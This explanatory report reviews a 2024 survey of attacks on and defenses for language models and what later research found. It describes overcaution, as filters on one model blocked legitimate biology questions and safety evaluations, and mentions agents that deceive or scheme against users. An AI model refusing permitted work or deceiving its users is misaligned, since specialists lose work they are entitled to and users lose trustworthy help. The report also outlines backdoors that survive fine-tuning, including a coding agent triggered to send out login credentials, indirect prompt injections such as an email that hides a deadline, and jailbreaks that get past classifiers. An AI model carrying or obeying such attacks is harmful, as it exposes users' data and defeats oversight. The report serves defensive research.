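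Version 3 also puts unlearning here, although its aim is different: to remove dangerous or private knowledge so that there is nothing left to refuse. Training normally lowers the loss on the target text. In the basic method, by Yao and colleagues (2023), the developer raises it instead, changing the parameters by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

where ℒ is now the loss on the unwanted text and η sets the size of the step. Later methods add a second objective to protect the model's general knowledge, which otherwise suffers too.

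Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), protects models whose weights are public. A developer first installs a safeguard, for instance by restricting hazardous knowledge. The developer then repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, measures how safe the result is, and adjusts the original weights so that the model stays safe after the attack. This is adversarial training with the perturbation applied to the weights instead of the prompt. Cui and colleagues report that TAR's safeguards remain effective even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

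That verdict was too generous. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested TAR and a related method by Rosati, which the survey also covers, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024). They found that small changes to the attacker's fine-tuning setup could defeat the protection, so resistance to the attacks simulated in training was poor evidence that a model would resist others.

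Unlearning has done no better. Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned "unlearned" models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that could not be inferred from the fine-tuning data. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the knowledge was still in the weights. Che and colleagues (2025) could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should work better, but AISI reported in October 2026 that this protection was also "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". AISI tested protein models, so the result may not carry over to language models.

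The survey itself lists milder limits for safety fine-tuning: safety can conflict with usefulness, having experts write safety examples is expensive, and Rosati's method covers only attacks by supervised fine-tuning and needs paired safe and unsafe examples.

**Model merging.** A developer can combine two models that started from the same pre-trained network by averaging their corresponding weights, so a weight of 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4. This often works because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, and different tasks change different weights. Zhao and colleagues (2024) used merging to balance safety against over-refusal. They computed one update that pushes the model away from harmful answers and another that counteracts excessive caution, then merged the two. Cui's team calls merging a complement to other defenses. Little theory explains why a merged model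 should be safe, a small set of harmful examples may lead to overfitting, and developers can't easily control how much over-refusal remains.

### Tests against adaptive attackers

Most of the defenses in the survey did well in the papers that introduced them, but researchers usually tested them on old attack prompts or with a general-purpose search algorithm that took no account of the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each. The attacks broke all 12, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

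| Type of defense | Defenses tested | Success of adaptive attacks | Closest technique in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% on all three | Inference guidance |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% on MetaSecAlign, 100% on the others | Adversarial training |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% on PIGuard, above 90% on the others | Content filtering |
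| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% on MELON, or 95% for an attacker who knew its design | None |

The survey's defense chapter names none of the 12 defenses that Nasr's team tested, but it covers three of their four types. The type it leaves out relies on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Nasr's team did not test model merging, so how well it holds up is unknown.

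The success rates can't be compared across defenses because the team used each defense's own benchmark. The conditions also favored the attackers, who could use large amounts of computing time and, when facing a detector, could see its confidence score, which a real service might hide. But the team also ran a competition with over 500 human participants, who had only limited feedback. On the scenarios where both competed, the humans together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

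The min-max formula makes the results for trained defenses less surprising. Developers trained Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign on attack examples they had prepared, largely without the formula's inner maximum, which searches for the worst attack on the current model. Nasr and colleagues point out that, in image recognition, only training that included this search gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searched over.

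OpenAI has since reported good results from using an automated attacker in training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in an internal test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. OpenAI also reports fewer refusals of harmless requests and better resistance to jailbreaks from attackers that had supplied no training data. These results count against the survey's pessimism about adversarial training. But the remaining 0.21% still matters if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, which they aren't quite, an attacker who made 1,000 would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

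### Safeguards in deployed models

The best public evidence on filters in real use comes from Anthropic. Its Constitutional Classifiers are models trained to spot requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, following a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The first version, in 2025, needed 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic. It also checked questions and answers separately, so it could miss an answer that looked harmless without the question.

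Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a two-stage replacement that uses less computation. In the first stage, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal activations, which adds almost no computation because the chatbot already produces them while writing. If the score is high, a separate classifier reads the whole exchange, and the system combines both scores. About 5.5% of traffic reached this second stage. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, and it used 3.5% of the computation of the team's version of the older design.

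Testers spent about 1,700 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to jailbreak the newer design. They found one method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, and none that worked on all eight. At the older design's discovery rate, they would have found about four such methods, so the evidence of improvement rests on very few discoveries. No participant in the bounty program found a jailbreak for all eight questions in an intermediate version either, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

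A refusal rate of one in 2,000 is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about dangerous subjects. Specialists can be blocked far more often. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its filters blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this as a tradeoff for releasing the model sooner, and reports that an update in August reduced these diversions by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. The filters also hindered safety research. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or handed them to another model.

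OpenAI likewise combines trained refusals with classifiers, including some that use the model's activations, and looks for abuse afterwards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also warns that the extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

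Outside testers have found that such layers slow attacks but don't prevent them. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, but they still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found a similar pattern across 7,826 harmful requests. Disguising requests in fixed ways almost never worked any more, and most attacks that still succeeded adapted to the model's answers.

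Whether a safeguard that falls in six hours has failed depends on the standard. Nasr's team uses the standard of computer security, where a defense isn't secure if someone can beat it with a day of rented computing time. Defenders reply that many attackers will give up sooner. Even Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers as one part of a larger defense. A successful jailbreak may also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham's team applied two jailbreak methods to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less. Delay also helps only if the company notices and fixes the flaw, because once an expert has spent six hours finding a universal jailbreak, others can copy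 it in a minute.

These defenses don't help much once a developer has published a model's weights, because whoever runs the model can leave out the filters. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

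## Which open problems does it name, and where do they stand?

The survey raises seven open problems by this report's count, and none of them is solved. They appear in the "Limitation and Future Work" passages on attacks, the "Challenges" and "Future Work" passages on defenses, and a short closing Discussion. Some are addressed to attackers. For example, Cui and colleagues advise them to make attacks that survive later fine-tuning.

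| Problem | Status in late 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors after later fine-tuning | Partly answered | Training that removes backdoors but keeps refusals |
| Realistic threat models | Partly answered | Data on attacks in real use |
| Privacy attacks that see only text | Partly answered | Reliable membership tests for large models |
| Energy-latency attacks | Partly answered | Limits that don't cut off hard but honest requests |
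| Safety without over-refusal | Partly answered | Good service for specialists in sensitive fields |
| Evaluation through real use | Partly answered | Studies that follow deployed models over time |
| Theory and interpretability | Open | Guarantees, and a way to measure "parity" |

### Backdoors after later fine-tuning

Because the survey expects clean fine-tuning to wear attacks away, it urges attackers to build ones that last and defenders to keep fine-tuning.

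Three of the survey's authors have since studied such attacks. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), Cui, Han and colleagues planted backdoors in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models judged the sentiment of short texts, and the trigger made them refuse to answer. The team then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task, and then on mathematics and programming. In the largest model, an ordinary backdoor worked 46% of the time at first and never after the clean examples. A backdoor designed to last still worked at least 99% of the time in all three models after both rounds. Backdoors made with BadEdit also lasted but worked only about half the time.

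The difference comes down to how clean training affects the backdoor. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger works well. One small step of clean fine-tuning changes it to roughly

$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_c)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,(g_b\cdot g_c)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, η is the step size, and g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. Suppose L_b is 0.5 and η is 0.1. If the product of the gradients is −2, the loss rises to 0.7 and the backdoor weakens. If the product is +2, the loss falls to 0.3, so the user's clean training strengthens the backdoor. The lasting backdoors had gradients that pointed in much the same direction as those of the clean task.

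In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested larger models working as coding agents. The backdoored agent sent a file of login credentials to the attacker when the trigger appeared in a code file. Clean fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 7% in a 30-billion-parameter one. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then left these rates almost unchanged, at 20% and 8%. After both stages, a strengthened backdoor still worked 76% of the time in the smaller model and 36% in the larger one. The attacker had no access to the developer's training data. But the backdoored 30-billion-parameter model solved only 6.7% of a set of programming tasks, compared with 33.7% for the clean original, so a careful developer might have noticed a problem.

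Clean fine-tuning therefore helps against simple backdoors, but the survey notes elsewhere that harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. *DataRx* (2026) reports that higher learning rates generally improved accuracy on the user's task while weakening safety. This challenges earlier work that found ordinary users unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) recounts that He and colleagues (2024) selected harmless examples whose gradients or internal representations resembled those of harmful data, and found that training on them made models less safe.

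One proposed remedy may make the backdoor problem worse. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as forgetting and tries methods that help models retain what they learned earlier. In the 2025 experiments by Cui and colleagues, such methods also preserved the backdoor. It worked 67% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics and programming, but 100% of the time when the team mixed in old examples or froze part of the model. Those old examples came from the task that carried the backdoor, so mixing in safety examples might not have the same effect. Another possible defense is to detect inputs that contain the trigger. One detector caught 99% of them in these experiments, but it also flagged 10% of clean inputs.

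### Realistic threat models

The survey asks for attacks tested under realistic conditions and suggests that prompt injections may become easier to detect. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the best public test so far, a contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models that were using tools, writing code or operating a computer. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas.

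In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and a hidden instruction in a marketing email leads it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user could find this in the log of the agent's actions, but such logs are often too long to check. The harmful action is also harder to notice than a payment to a stranger because it resembles the task.

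This is evidence against Cui and colleagues' hope about detection, at least when users have to do the detecting. Automated detectors have more information, but Nasr's team got past all four it tested. Better-trained models may be more promising. Attackers succeeded less often against GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's internal test than against any model in the contest, although the two tests used different attacks.

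The contest was only partly realistic. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker would have to find out. But they could not build up an attack over several turns. Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not an estimate of how often such attacks happen. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, so the results may not carry over to agents that use it.

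### Privacy attacks that see only text

The survey lists developing membership inference attacks that work from text alone as an open problem, since many commercial services return only text. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. It estimates the hidden probabilities from how close the model's predicted words are in meaning to the real ones. On open models, it did about as well as attacks that see the probabilities, but Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that those attacks often do little better than guessing on pre-training data.

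Cui and colleagues also expect extraction to decline, but this has not happened for every model. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 memorized passages from ChatGPT for about $200. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues used a jailbreak to get Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77% without a jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%.

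The gap between GPT-4.1 and the others suggests that developers can make extraction much harder. However, copies and quotations of a famous novel appear all over the web, and models memorize repeated text more easily. The experiment therefore shows little about the risk to a private record that appears only once in the training data.

### Energy-latency attacks

Slowdown attacks have become a more concrete problem since the survey appeared, because reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these models may reason at excessive length even about 2+3. This fits the survey's remark about LLaMA models and needless calculations but does not supply the missing data. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report one attack that increased the work up to 46-fold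 and another that produced an average of about 18,800 reasoning tokens.

Making a model do extra work does not necessarily slow down other users. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, ran a server on which half to three quarters of the requests came from an attacker seeking very long answers. Other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for the first word, and the attacker mainly increased their own bill. Modern servers update the set of requests they are working on after every token, so a short request can finish while a long one continues.

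But when the team overloaded the memory that all requests share, the first word took up to 742 times as long to arrive, because the server had to hold back new requests and repeatedly interrupt old ones. The tests used one type of graphics card and mainly an 8-billion-parameter model, so they do not show how a large commercial service would perform.

As a defense, Gu and colleagues propose a work budget, and they stress that it should cover the model's reasoning as well as its visible answer. If the library chatbot limits only its visible answers to 200 words, an attacker can still make it reason at great length beforehand. A limit on the reasoning would prevent this, but might also cut off a member with a hard question. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes another option, a monitor that stops the reasoning when it seems to be making no progress. Without the monitor, one attack kept a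 small reasoning model running for more than 428 seconds. The monitor saves computation, but a user whose request contained hidden hostile text would still get no answer.

### Safety without over-refusal

In version 2 of the survey, Cui and colleagues say a defense should increase safety and reduce over-refusal without making the model less useful. They credit Zhao's model-merging work with a start on this, but note that it covered only general safety issues and models of up to 13 billion parameters. In version 3, they call for a "win-win situation" and suggest automating the search for useful safety examples, or using reinforcement learning to adjust a model's answers.

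OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method of the second kind. Developers reward the model for the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules, instead of training it to either comply or refuse. If someone asked for a neighbor's reading list, the library chatbot could decline but explain how members can see their own records. OpenAI reports that this made models safer and more helpful, especially on questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses.

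Filters have also become more precise, so the three goals are achievable for most users. However, the filters on Claude Fable 5 still noticeably hinder some specialists, such as biologists and security researchers, in order to keep everyone else safe.

### Evaluation through real use

In their Discussion, Cui and colleagues point out that an attack's success is easier to measure than a defense's. They warn of a "false sense of security" and want tests to reflect real use, including repeated fine-tuning by customers. The adaptive attacks by Nasr's team have since justified the warning.

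Fixed collections of attacks also go out of date quickly. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their contest every quarter with new scenarios and current models. Such contests show what skilled people can do now, but their results are hard to compare over time because the attacks, scenarios and models all change at once.

Even a simple comparison of a model's safety before and after fine-tuning can mislead. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup made safety scores vary surprisingly widely. A company that gets a good score from one fine-tuning run may have been lucky, so it should repeat both the training and the test.

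The survey makes two more proposals for red teaming. The first, to have language models generate varied test cases on their own, is now ordinary practice at large companies. The second is to have the target model help find its own weaknesses, but the survey doesn't explain how testers would know whether the model had reported them all.

Longitudinal studies, as the survey calls them, are still rare. The backdoor experiments described above follow models through several rounds of training, but in a laboratory and with tasks the researchers chose. They don't show what happens to a chatbot's safety over a year of updates, new tools and changing users.

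### Theory and interpretability

The survey uses "safety-capability parity" for the demand by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt that safety mechanisms be as sophisticated as the model. In the contest, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and the easiest to attack. Greater capability therefore doesn't by itself make a model secure. But parity is hard to test, because the survey gives no way to measure how sophisticated a safety mechanism is.

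Cui and colleagues also ask whether developers could completely eliminate non-robust features, which are patterns that help a model make predictions but that tiny changes to the input can flip. An image classifier, for example, may rely on a faint texture that people can't see. On this question, the survey cites *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), in which Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli prove, in a formal model, that no language model can learn every computable function, so any general-purpose model will sometimes give false answers. The proof doesn't settle the survey's question, because a model could give false answers without being sensitive to tiny changes. The survey's journal version still includes the paper in its reference list.

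Researchers have made more theoretical progress on narrower questions. The gradient argument about backdoors leads to a testable prediction. Zhan and colleagues varied a backdoor's initial strength and its compatibility with clean training separately, and found that both were associated with better survival. Interpretability also has practical uses, such as the probes in Anthropic's classifiers. But neither line of work guarantees that a deployed model is safe.

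### What later surveys add

The largest gap in the 2024 survey is its coverage of agents. It mentions tool calls as a route for prompt injection, but it has no section on agents and doesn't cover what changes when a model can act. A misled agent may delete a file or send a password to a stranger, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would.

Both later surveys cover autonomous agents. Li and Fung give them their own category of risk, which includes the possibility that an agent pursues the wrong goal, deceives its users or schemes against them. These risks don't require an outside attacker, so they don't fit the 2024 survey's scheme of attacks and defenses. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety at Scale*, cover agents alongside language, vision and image-generating models. They stress the need for more comprehensive evaluation, defenses that work at scale and sustainable data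 practices, the first two of which overlap with the 2024 survey's list. They also call for international collaboration, whereas Cui's team leaves the work to researchers.

Several of the 2024 survey's directions are too general to test. No experiment could show that researchers had failed to "refine both attack and defense strategies", and no one can judge whether a method achieves a "win-win" without an agreed measure of safety and usefulness. The more specific proposals are more useful. Cui and colleagues suggest using latent adversarial training during fine-tuning, adding adversarial training to pre-training, and testing defenses against the worst fine-tuning attacks that researchers can devise. Such tests have already exposed the weaknesses of TAR.
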